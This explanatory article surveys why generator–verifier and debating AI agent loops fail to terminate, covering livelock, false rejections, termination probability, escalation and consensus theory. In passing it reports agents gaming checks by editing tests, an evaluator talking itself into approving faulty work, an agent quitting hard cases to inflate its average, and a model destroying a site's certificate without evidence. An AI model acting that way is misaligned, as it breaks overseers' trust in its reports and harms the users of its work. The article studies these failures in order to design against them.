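# Detecting endless retry loops between generator and verifier AI agents

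## What is a generator–verifier loop, and what does it mean for one never to end?

In a generator–verifier loop, one AI agent produces a piece of work and a second agent, or an ordinary program, checks it and sends it back with reasons until it passes. Companies use these loops mostly to write and review software, and researchers have also applied them to mathematical reasoning, web design and multi-step planning. A run succeeds when the checker correctly accepts the work. If the checker never accepts and nothing else in the system stops the run, the two can keep exchanging revisions and objections for as long as someone pays for the computing.

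*VReAct* (2026), a paper on building verification into agents, defines an agent as a language model in a control loop: it receives a goal, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and continues until it decides it has finished. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness runs the agents, carries out their tool calls, passes messages between them and controls what happens next. Microsoft (2026) calls the harness "the scaffolding that turns a language model into an agent". In the loops described here, the generator is the agent that produces or revises the work, and the verifier is the agent or program that accepts the work or rejects it with a reason. An attempt is one run of the generator followed by one run of the verifier.

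### Why a second party does the checking

The simplest design has no verifier. In the agent frameworks most widely used today, a step ends when the agent's own output reports that it has ended (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, *Bounded Loops*, 2026). But agents judge their own work poorly. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published an account of building web pages and whole applications with several agents. An agent asked to grade its own work tended to praise it confidently even when a human observer would find it obviously mediocre. A separate evaluator was at first about as lenient. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. Several rounds of tuning its instructions made it more sceptical, which was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

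Bhardwaj and colleagues require two rules in addition to a second agent. The verifier reads the work but not the generator's account of it, so the generator can't persuade it to accept bad work. The generator also has no permission to write to the verifier's code or reference data, because it could otherwise edit the test instead of fixing the program. Neither rule guarantees that the two agents make different mistakes, which matters when the same model plays both roles.

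A side effect of separating the generator from the verifier is that the generator can no longer decide when to stop, as an agent that grades its own work can. It may have to submit another version even when it has no new ideas.

### Three arrangements

Critique-and-revise loops suit work that has no single right answer. In Anthropic's web-design experiment, the generator wrote a page from a short prompt. The verifier opened the page in a browser, clicked through it, took screenshots, scored it on four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and wrote a detailed critique. The generator then refined the page or, if the approach was not working, started again in a different style. Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook (Roitman, 2026), describes a general version in which the cycle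 repeats until the score passes a threshold or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

Verify and retry needs a check that returns pass or fail. Roitman's basic case is a program with a failing test. The harness runs the tests and ends the loop if they pass. Otherwise, it gives the generator the error messages and a list of earlier failures, applies the generator's patch, and runs the tests again. The verifier can also be a fallible model. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a loop that has the verifier vote several times on the same plan, then uses the number of accept votes and the history to determine whether to commit the plan or send it back for revision. They call this kind of loop a standard way for agents to correct faulty plans.

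In a debate, several agents answer the same question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasons, and defends or changes its own, so every debater is both generator and verifier. The harness, or a judge agent, compares the results and starts another round if they still differ. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) treats debate as a richer variant of the split between maker and checker, because forced disagreement counters a model's tendency to stop reconsidering once it is confident in its answer. If a debate is set to finish when the agents agree, persistent disagreement will keep it going until something external stops it.

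Agent loops moved quickly into everyday tools during 2026. In February OpenAI said its engineers tell Codex, its coding agent, to request reviews from other agents and "iterate in a loop until all agent reviewers are satisfied". Macedo reports that a slogan telling programmers to stop prompting their agents and design loops that prompt them reached several million viewers in one day in June. Roitman notes that Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now have built-in loop commands. Microsoft's harness has an opt-in feature that re-invokes an agent until a completion condition is met. Separate checkers have spread more slowly. Macedo classified fifty loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that 18% split maker from checker, while 78% ran a single agent. This suggests that many people have adopted the loop without a separate checker, though a catalogue of shared recipes is weak evidence of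 what companies run.

### A coder and a reviewer with an impossible ticket

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a ticket for its customer database with two requirements. The privacy team requires the system to erase every record containing a customer's name as soon as that customer closes an account. The auditors require it to keep a log of every account change, including the customer's name, for ninety days. Nobody noticed that these requirements conflict: closing an account is a change, so the system must log the customer's name when it is also required to erase it.

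The coding agent's first version leaves the log intact, and the reviewing agent rejects it because the log still contains a departed customer's name. The second version removes the name, and the reviewer rejects it because the log now has an entry with no name. Every rejection is correct and every fix addresses the complaint that prompted it, but the third version looks like the first and the fourth looks like the second.

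No program can meet both requirements, so someone with authority over them has to change one. A capable coder or reviewer may well notice this, but whether that helps depends on the harness. If the harness recognises only "accept" and "reject with a reason", the reviewer's remark that the ticket contradicts itself goes back to the coder as just another reason for rejection.

### How a run can end

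Bhardwaj and colleagues give a run exactly five possible endings, which they name DONE, HALT, PAUSE, KILLED and ERROR. In plain words, with the coder and reviewer as the case:

| Ending | What has happened | The coder and the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The verifier passed an attempt | Possible only by mistake: the reviewer overlooks one requirement |
| Stopped without success | A limit on attempts, time or money ran out | The harness cuts the exchange off after, say, ten attempts |
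| Waiting for a human | The run needs a person's approval and does not have it yet | The harness holds the case until a manager approves a change to the ticket |
| Killed | Someone used the off switch | An engineer sees the bill and cancels the run |
| Checker broken | The verifier could not form a verdict | The reviewer's own test data has gone missing |

Only the first ending is a judgment of the work's quality. The second and the last are easy to confuse because an unreadable file can cause either. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish them by which agent is responsible for the file. If the generator was supposed to write it, the verifier should reject the work, and the rejection uses up one of the generator's attempts. If the file belongs to the verifier, the run should end with an error. A harness that records a broken checker as a rejection sends the generator back to fix something it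 has no permission to change, so one missing file can cause an endless loop.

Macedo's scheme further divides the unsuccessful endings into "blocked", "stalled" (several rounds without progress) and "exhausted" (the budget has run out), and adds a "no-op" for runs that had nothing to do. Of the fifty loops in the catalogue, 74% have named endings like these. For the others, whoever reads the result has to work out how the run ended.

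### Livelock, deadlock and slow progress

A run that never ends reaches none of the five. This can happen in two ways, both of which computer scientists had named long before language models existed.

In a deadlock, every agent waits for another and none acts. *The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting on Another Agent*, a July 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a research agent that asks a retrieval agent for a document. The retrieval agent waits for the query to be clarified, and the research agent will not reply until it has the document. The coder and the reviewer would deadlock if the coder asked which requirement came first and waited for an answer, while the reviewer waited for new code before responding.

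In a livelock, the agents keep acting but the task never advances, as with the alternating versions of the account-closing code. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), a paper on an agent that repairs programs for AI chips, describes the same pattern in such agents, which without limits can swing between failed states or resubmit nearly identical fixes. A simple timer can detect a deadlock because the messages stop, but in a livelock they keep flowing, much as they do in a run that is making progress.

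Some runs are making progress, but slowly. In one of Anthropic's design runs, the task was a website for a Dutch art museum, and by the ninth round the generator had produced a polished but predictable page. On the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms. The engineer running the experiment had not seen such a leap from a single pass before. A limit of nine rounds would have prevented it, so a few uneventful rounds are poor proof of a livelock. But this one case hardly shows that more rounds usually help, because scores across the series generally rose and then levelled off, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. A rising score does not prove progress either. Wu and colleagues find that when the verifier and reviser both make errors, the share of plans accepted can rise while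 the share of valid plans falls. No record, however long, can rule out success on the next attempt, because eventual success is what theorists call a liveness property, a requirement that no finite record can show to be violated.

A loop can also stop too early. Anthropic found that some models began wrapping up prematurely as they approached what they took to be the limit of their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It calls this "context anxiety" and reports that it was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largely gone in Opus 4.5. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* raises the possibility that an agent able to negotiate when it stops could quit hard cases to improve its average. Its harness therefore tracks turns, rounds and time independently of what the agent reports.

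### What "endless" means in practice

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "infinite agentic loop" as a path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective condition for stopping. Such a run is not literally infinite, since it ends when the money or context runs out or someone loses patience. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code and confirmed 68 such defects in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the repositories, but the scan covered only defects visible in the structure of the code and left out agents that merely fail to make progress, as the coder and the reviewer do.

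Cost can grow faster than the number of attempts because many harnesses resend the whole history to the model at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the cost of *n* turns is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so ten turns cost 55 units and a hundred cost 5,050. Discounts for repeated text reduce the cost, and summarising old messages can break the pattern altogether. Roitman puts an ordinary twenty-round loop at about 40 cents, and a runaway one without a budget at hundreds of dollars in a night. However, the size of the bill doesn't show whether a loop was runaway. Anthropic spent $124 and about four hours on one run that built a working music program.

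A full context window used to end the run, which incidentally stopped loops that would otherwise have continued. Newer harnesses summarise the older messages or start a fresh agent that reads its predecessor's notes from a file. Long useful runs depend on these techniques, but useless runs can continue because of them too. A careless summary can even prolong the loop. If it omits the fact that the coder has already tried removing the name, the coder may well try it again.

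Without another way to stop, the loop runs until somebody notices it and loses patience. But it is hard to notice, because in a livelock "every span looks healthy", according to tianpan.co. A span is one recorded step in a monitoring system. The coder returns valid code on time, and the reviewer returns a correct, well-argued rejection. No call fails and no timer expires, so an alarm that watches for errors in single steps doesn't go off. The fault is in the sequence, and can be found only by comparing attempts, such as the fourth with the second.

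### Stopping and escalating

A bound, meaning a limit that the harness enforces whatever the agents say, will stop the coder and the reviewer, but it won't reveal that the ticket contradicts itself. Escalation means handing an unresolved case to a human, with the information needed to decide it. Roitman lists what the handover should contain: the original task word for word, a summary of what the agents tried, the reason for escalating and the evidence for it, the saved state so that work can resume, and a suggested next step marked as a suggestion. Here the handover could be short: the two requirements, the two alternating versions, the objection to each, and the question of which requirement should take priority. A manager could probably answer in minutes. If the only record were a log entry reading "maximum attempts reached", somebody would have to notice it and then reconstruct the conflict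 from the transcripts.

Harnesses respond very differently when a loop reaches its limit. Roitman's model loop calls the same escalation routine whether it has stalled, exceeded its budget or used up its steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget so that even a hard stop leaves a written handoff. In Wu and colleagues' framework, a loop that has used up its rounds commits its current plan. That may be reasonable on a benchmark, where some answer is better than none. On the account-closing ticket, it would ship code that breaks one of the two requirements without anyone knowing.

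An approval step does not replace escalation. Human approval appears in 36% of the loops Macedo examined, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions. The approver typically signs off work that is ready to take effect. The coder and the reviewer never produce such work, so the approver never hears from them.

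## Why does a verifier keep rejecting?

The account-closing ticket keeps failing because nobody could write the program it describes. Other loops fail on tasks that are possible, but their records can look much the same, with a series of rejections and a reason for each. The right fix depends on the cause. Another attempt may succeed if the reviewer occasionally misreads code, but retrying won't help if the coder lacks a password it needs.

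### Impossible tasks and missing facts

A requirement can be impossible to meet even if it doesn't contradict another one. Suppose a ticket says that a page must load within 50 milliseconds, but the page has to wait for a supplier's server that takes 200 milliseconds to respond. The coder's first version takes 240 milliseconds, the second 215 and the third 206. The reviewer correctly rejects all three. Each version is faster than the last, so the loop seems to be making progress, but no version can load in less than 200 milliseconds.

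Alternation between two versions doesn't prove that requirements conflict either, because agents can break one requirement while fixing another even when a single program could satisfy both. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested coding agents whose users kept adding requests. When an agent failed a stage and received a report of the failure, it got the whole stage right within the two permitted revisions only 15.4% of the time. Of the repairs that fixed the requirement they addressed, 20.9% left another one unmet. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) describes one such regression in a messaging program with 56 requirements. The function for deleting a chat history had worked, but it partly stopped working in the third round while the agents fixed other things. Both experiments ended after two or three revisions, so they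 show that fixes can undo each other but not how long this would go on.

Sometimes the task is possible but the generator lacks a fact it needs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a supervisor agent that had to log in to a service through a second agent, which knew the required username format. The second agent did not share the format and the supervisor did not ask for it, so the logins failed repeatedly and the task failed. A missing permission has a similar effect. If the reviewer insists on a new column in a database that the coder is not allowed to edit, the coder can only submit more workarounds, which the reviewer will correctly reject.

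### When the objections are the problem

Some verifiers raise a new objection each round. For example, a verifier reviewing code rejects the first version for a missing error message, the second for a confusing function name, and the third for not handling a currency the company has never used. The generator fixes every problem but gets no closer to acceptance.

Repeated rejections may still be useful. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent repeatedly compared a written plan with the 717,000 lines of code that the plan would change, reported defects in the plan and rewrote it. It made about 85 corrections over thirteen cycles, which averaged 35 minutes each, and found no defects on the fourteenth. Some of the records were lost, and the count assumes five corrections for each of those cycles. The number of affected files in the plan grew from 110 to 160,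 which suggests that many of the late objections concerned real omissions. A loop like this has to finish if the work has a finite number of faults and the fixes add no new ones.

The reviewer that invents a currency requirement has no such stock to use up. tianpan.co's *The Verifier Loop That Couldn't Converge* attributes repeated rejection to the randomness of language models. According to the post, the same draft can get different verdicts on different runs, and a verdict can also change because the draft's revision history has grown. The post is an engineer's opinion and includes no measurements. The arithmetic below corrects its diagnosis.

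A false rejection occurs when the verifier rejects work that meets the requirement. Suppose the coder submits a correct function that adds up a list of invoices. The reviewer miscounts the steps of a loop and objects that the function skips the last invoice. The coder then adds the last invoice again at the end, so the function counts it twice and the next rejection is justified.

Estimates of how often models reject correct short programs have fallen considerably. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models programs along with their requirements. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) calculated from their results that the models rejected, on average, 41.9% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 60.7% when also asked to explain it and propose a fix. Farrag repeated the study with six newer models, and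 the rates on the same programs with the same scoring were 14.9% and 20.3%. Many of the programs labeled correct turned out to have real defects, which the models had often identified. With corrected labels, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. The 5.9% rate is the relevant one for a retry loop, since a generator can do little with a verdict alone.

Reviewing a change to a whole software project is much harder than reviewing a short function. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models review changes that coding agents had made to real projects, half correct and half wrong. Three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of the correct changes. The other seven rejected fewer but accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones. None of the ten was much better than chance at telling correct changes from wrong ones. Farrag's reviewers saw short functions with planted bugs, while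 these models saw mistakes that another agent had made and overlooked, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results. A company with a large codebase should expect results closer to BOBA's.

When reviewers wrongly reject a program, the reasons they give are mostly about its behaviour, and few concern style. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these reasons. In 48.2%, the model claimed a fault in the logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail, and in 14.1% it enforced a requirement that nobody had stated. These shares are rough because some of the programs were in fact defective. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics almost never invented objections on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, but regularly did so on programming-contest problems, where they traced the code incorrectly and then argued from the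 result. Even there, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones. In economic theory, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports objections that came from mismatched conventions or demanded needless generality, and a human had to separate them from the valid ones.

A verifier that uses ordinary software instead of a model can also reject correct work. The formal verifier described in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) rejected 57 of 334 correct programs, or 17%.

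Whether a false rejection damages good work depends partly on whether the generator can check the complaint. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct submissions from agents that could run the code, the work still passed after about 98% of the resulting repair rounds. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) blamed finished, correct work for a problem whose real cause lay in systems the agent could not inspect. Across 14 models, the agents damaged the work in between 12.5% and 60% of runs. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that it had no replacement for a website's security certificate, but removed the certificate anyway and took the secure site offline. The right response would have been to ask for the missing evidence, which an agent cannot do in a loop that allows only another revision.

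The value of acting on a rejection therefore depends on what the retry does as well as on the verifier's accuracy. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) expresses this as a threshold. In the simplest version, a retry repairs bad work with probability *r* and damages good work with probability *d*, and acting on rejections improves the results only if the share of correct rejections exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). If *r* is 30% and *d* is 2%, more than one rejection in sixteen must be correct. If *r* stays at 30% but *d* is 60%, as for the worst of the models that Mao and colleagues tested, more than two in three must be correct.

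Feedback can also be accurate but too vague to act on. The reviewer writes that the code "is not robust", and the coder adds a check for empty input. The reviewer repeats the comment, so the coder adds logging and then a second layer of error handling, without fixing the actual fault, a wrong exchange rate. Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of vague feedback by telling two models only that verification had failed, and repeating the message after each unsuccessful repair. The models needed about three rounds to fix as many mistakes as they fixed in one round when the message named the failing tests. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that models given vague feedback first settle on a plausible solution, then drift from it, and finally fall into a failure pattern that depends on the subject. In programming, the code grew more and more complex, much as it does in the example above.

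### A generator with nothing new to offer

Even a precise and correct objection achieves nothing if the generator resubmits essentially the same work. The coder might respond to the complaint about the exchange rate by renaming the variable that holds it, then rewriting the comment above it, without fixing the problem.

Models have some tendency to keep producing nearly the same text when they revise repeatedly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), models repeatedly revised their own texts, which quickly settled close to a version that further revision hardly changed. This is harmless if the verifier would accept that version. If it wouldn't, the generator is no longer trying versions different enough that the verifier might accept them.

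Constant change isn't a reliable sign of progress either. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, kept revising a set of instructions endlessly, swapping one framework for another and adding special cases although nothing had failed. It treated each reworded version as new. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "doom looping", in which a model keeps correcting itself within a single answer until it reaches its output limit. One model used thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode and continued looping even after writing "I am looping".

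### Errors that only look like rejections

In the remaining cases, nobody has evaluated the work. Suppose the harness requires a fixed format and the coder adds a friendly sentence before its answer. The harness can't parse the result and returns "invalid output". The coder interprets this as a rejection of its solution, so it changes the solution and keeps the friendly sentence.

*MASLab* (2025) found that format errors accounted for 22% to 57% of the failures of one multi-agent system, AgentVerse, depending on the question set. That test used a small model that is now well out of date. With Farrag's newer reviewers, a strict and a lenient program for extracting verdicts disagreed on only 28 of 30,597 answers. The problem has probably shrunk, although a yes or no is easier to format than most things a harness has to read.

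A broken checker can produce the same effect even when its output is readable. When Farrag reran Jin and Chen's testing software, the software counted the time taken to start a test process as part of the program's running time, and many correct programs failed on a busy machine. A coder that received those results would try to speed up code that wasn't slow. A broken checker can also accept bad programs. One set of tests in the same software defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 with bugs.

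### How often agents repeat themselves

The best-known count of such failures comes from MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues built from records of multi-agent systems. Six experts read 150 records from five systems and named the failures they saw, without starting from a list. Three of them then labelled fifteen records independently and revised the definitions until they largely agreed (a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), which resulted in 14 kinds of failure. A language model, whose labels matched the experts' somewhat less closely (0.77), applied the taxonomy to 1,642 records from seven systems.

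Step repetition, in which agents needlessly redo steps they have already completed, was the most common kind of failure at 15.7%. Failure to recognise the conditions that should end the exchange made up 12.4%, incorrect verification 9.1%, and failure to ask for clarification 6.8%. The shares for all 14 kinds add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of the recorded failures, not the proportion of runs affected.

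The systems ran mostly on GPT-4o and other models of that generation, and current models may fail in different proportions. Repetition by itself is also a poor sign of failure, because an agent that repeats its steps may simply be thorough. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents investigating technical faults and found step repetition in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

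### The chance of never ending

All these causes affect one quantity. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the verifier accepts attempt *k*, given that it has rejected every earlier one. The loop outlasts *n* attempts with probability

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

and the probability that it never ends is the value this product approaches as *n* grows. If *p*ₖ is the same positive number each time, the product shrinks to zero. The loop then ends with certainty, although with *p* at 1% it takes a hundred attempts on average.

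If the chance of acceptance falls from one attempt to the next, the loop may no longer be certain to end. For example, if the chance on attempt *k* is *p*ₖ = 1/(*k* + 1)², it is a quarter on the first attempt, a ninth on the second and a sixteenth on the third. The chance of rejection on attempt *k* is then *k*(*k* + 2)/(*k* + 1)², and multiplying these chances over the first *n* attempts gives the share of runs still going, (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)). This share approaches one half as *n* grows, so half of all runs never end, even though the verifier could accept any given attempt. In general, if no *p*ₖ equals 1, the loop is certain to end exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is infinite.

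| Chance that the verifier accepts attempt *k* | Still running after 10 attempts | After 100 | Never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% every time | 1.2% | practically none | 0% |
| 1/(*k* + 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0%, but the average length is infinite |
| 1/(*k* + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0% (an impossible task) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real agents seem to fix a smaller share of their remaining mistakes as the rounds go on. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment with the repeated message, the two models fixed about 30% of their mistakes in the first round. If they had kept fixing 30% of what was left, they would have fixed 94% after eight rounds. They fixed 54–59%, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Part of the decline may come from the models fixing the easy mistakes first, which would lower the repair rate even if they performed as well as before. Either way,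 the tenth attempt is worth much less than the first. We can't tell from eight rounds whether the models would eventually have fixed the remaining mistakes.

Under the formula, a verifier that decided every case by tossing a coin would accept after two attempts on average, whatever the quality of the work, so randomness alone doesn't keep a loop going. Loops become endless when the chance of acceptance is zero or shrinks towards zero, and a consistent verifier with a fixed misunderstanding can cause this more reliably than an erratic one.

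### Twenty checks, five passes

A strict verifier can take many rounds to accept even good work. If it applies 20 independent checks and each wrongly rejects good work 5% of the time, good work passes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It therefore needs about 2.8 rounds on average, assuming the generator doesn't make it worse between rounds.

The loop runs longer if the work must pass several times in a row, with any objection resetting the count. To get *m* passes in a row, the work must first get *m* − 1 and then pass once more, or else start again. The average number of rounds this takes is therefore *E*ₘ = (*E*ₘ₋₁ + 1)/*p*. With *p* at 36%, the averages for one to five passes are 2.8, 11, 32, 93 and 262. Cutting the error rate of each check from 5% to 1% would reduce the average for five passes to fewer than ten rounds, so a designer who wants several passes should improve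 the checks first.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a well-known system for writing mathematical proofs that accepts a proof only after it passes verification five times. The verifier lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, and the generator revises the proof. With each of three models, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% on their own, even when the best of 32 tries was chosen.

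Huang and Yang noticed that the verifier sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would count as gaps, though they did not measure its error rate. An optional step reviews the list of faults and deletes the mistaken ones. If the generator disagrees with an objection, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. Both measures should make a false objection less likely to recur.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which reran the published code, reports that the loop stops after ten failures in a row or 30 iterations, and that 100 copies run in parallel. If every check uses up an iteration, the hypothetical verifier with 20 checks would accept a correct proof within 30 iterations in about one run in ten. With 100 independent copies, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Even so, the rerun found no solution for two problems.

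### When errors repeat

These examples assume that the 20 checks err independently and that each verdict on the same work is independent of the earlier ones. The product formula doesn't require independence, because *p*ₖ already takes the earlier rejections into account. However, anyone who measures a verifier's error rate once and uses it for every later round is assuming independence.

How often a verifier repeatedly rejects good work depends on whether its errors are independent, as well as on its average error rate. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of good work. If the errors are independent, ten false rejections in a row will happen once in ten billion cases. But a verifier that rejects everything on one task in ten and never errs on the rest can have the same 10% average, and good work on those tasks will never pass, however often the generator submits it.

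The evidence points towards the second picture. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to check the work of agents. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every case for their task, good or bad. Similarly, a formal verifier gives the same program the same answer every time. Reviewers whose errors were independent from round to round would rarely cause endless loops. Even one that rejected 58% of correct changes, the worst rate in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, would accept good work after 2.4 rounds on average. When a verifier rejects good work ten times in a row, a persistent misunderstanding is a much better explanation than bad luck.

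### Passing bad work by persistence

Some randomness in the verifier eventually lets good work through, but it also lets bad work through. If the verifier has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting work that does not meet the requirement, and its errors are independent, then 50 attempts at a task the generator cannot do will produce an acceptance with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, even if the work never improves. With a limit of three attempts, the probability is 6%, so limiting retries protects the quality of the results as well as the budget.

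Farrag's reviewers accepted about 1% of buggy short programs, but the lenient reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment would pass most wrong changes at the first or second attempt, so two per cent is not a pessimistic figure. Loops with a lenient reviewer rarely run long, because the reviewer soon passes broken software on to users.

A second opinion helps if it is independent. tianpan.co suggests giving the accepted version to a fresh copy of the verifier that has not seen the revision history. Requiring two passes in a row would cut the 64% to about 2%, but good work facing the verifier with 20 checks would need 11 rounds instead of 2.8. The reduction disappears if both verdicts share a mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a flawed lemma that both the proposer and the verifier believe, which would pass the whole procedure undetected.

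## Why do debating agents fail to reach agreement?

A company that distrusts a single reviewer could have several agents argue about the work until they agree. This may catch more mistakes, but it adds another way for a run to go on forever. The best-known debates in AI safety research end whether or not the debaters agree, so they don't have this problem.

### Debates that always end

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Because the agents compete, they are not expected to agree.

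Later protocols changed what the debaters must compute but still guaranteed that the debate would end. The original proposal could require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced this to a polynomial number. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) runs for a set number of rounds. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), one debater makes a claim about each step of a computation, and the other accepts or challenges it. A challenge ends the debate, and the verifier rules on the disputed claim. If there is no challenge, the first debater wins. Every debate has a winner as long as the judge delivers a verdict, but the winner may be wrong.

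Many engineered pipelines use agreement in place of a judge. For example, OpenAI advises looping until all agent reviewers are satisfied, a phrase that includes no limit. Research systems tend to have stricter stopping rules. According to *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), the leading ones run for a fixed number of rounds and may stop sooner if, for example, a majority agrees.

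### Three agents that never agree

Suppose three agents have to choose a database for a new product, and they start with three different answers, A, B and C. They then read each other's reasons at the same time, and each is persuaded by a different colleague. Agent 1 adopts agent 2's previous answer, agent 2 adopts agent 3's, and agent 3 adopts agent 1's.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
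| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 | A | B | C |

The fourth round is the same as the first, so the debate will never end if the agents continue like this. They keep disagreeing even though each one changes its position in every round.

Small changes to the procedure have large effects. If agents 1 and 2 start with A and agent 3 with B, the B passes from agent to agent forever. A harness that requires unanimity would never stop, but one that accepts a majority would choose A in any round. Taking turns may help, depending on the order. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 start with A, B and C. If agent 3 moves first and agent 2 second, all three hold A after two moves. If they move in the order 1, 2, 3, A soon disappears, but B and C keep replacing each other.

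The cycle also breaks if each agent tosses a coin in every round to decide whether to adopt its colleague's answer or keep its own. The three agents are then certain to agree eventually, after five and a third rounds on average. However, they are equally likely to settle on A, B or C, regardless of which database is best.

Real debating agents do get stuck. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, describe pairs of agents that repeatedly swap answers, and others that hold on to different answers round after round. They call the second pattern "persistent deadlock", but it is a livelock because the agents are still talking. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, often giving one debate several labels. In some, the consensus oscillated between answers. When they compared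 failed and successful debates, they found premature consensus in 71% of the failed ones and 20% of the successful ones. All of these debates had ended, so they don't show how long an oscillation would have lasted.

### Agreement, validity and termination

Distributed systems theory studies how separate computers, or processes, can settle on one value. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the three classic requirements for doing so. Agreement means that no two working processes decide on different values. Validity means that a working process proposed the chosen value. Termination means that every working process eventually decides, which makes it a liveness property.

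Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to achieve together. Processes that always choose 17 will agree and terminate, but the result is invalid if no process proposed 17. If each process chooses its own proposal, the results are valid and arrive promptly, but they may differ. Processes that never decide can't disagree or choose an invalid value, but they don't terminate. A chosen value can meet all three requirements and still be incorrect.

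In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee all three of agreement, validity (the chosen value is one that a process proposed) and termination in an asynchronous system, where messages can take any length of time, if even one process may crash. The other processes can't tell whether a silent process has crashed or is just slow. They may wait forever for its message, or decide without it when it would have changed the outcome.

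The proof first shows that some starting position leaves the outcome open. Suppose every process in a vote proposes "no", and the proposals are changed to "yes" one at a time. If each position had a fixed outcome, changing one particular process's proposal would have to switch the result. But if that process crashed before sending anything, the others couldn't tell the two positions apart and would have to decide the same way in both. At least one of the positions must therefore allow either outcome. The proof then shows that, from any open position, messages can arrive in an order that keeps the outcome open forever, even if every message eventually arrives. The proof only establishes that such an order exists, so a good protocol may still finish almost every time.

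Several methods get round the result, each by giving up one of its assumptions. With a timeout, processes treat a long silence as a crash, which works if messages at some point start arriving within a bounded time (partial synchrony). A failure detector tells processes which of the others seem to have crashed. With randomisation, as with the coin in the database example, an unlucky sequence can last a long time, but the probability that it lasts forever is zero. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for systems of autonomous agents, acknowledges that its agreement protocol has none of these methods and therefore only assumes that the protocol will terminate.

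### What carries over to language models

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that teams of language models share the basic structure of distributed systems, since their members exchange messages and work at the same time. But it points out that the teams' messages are in natural language, which can be ambiguous, and that their failures can be semantic and probabilistic. Unlike a crashed server, which stops replying, an agent that makes a semantic error still sends a fluent reply, and the harness has no simple way to recognise it as a failure.

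The 1985 theorem is a poor explanation for most stalled debates. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agents aren't deterministic. The harness can also set timeouts and make the final decision itself, while the theorem concerns processes with no reliable coordinator. In the database example, no message was late and no agent crashed. The agents failed to agree because nothing in their procedure made their answers converge.

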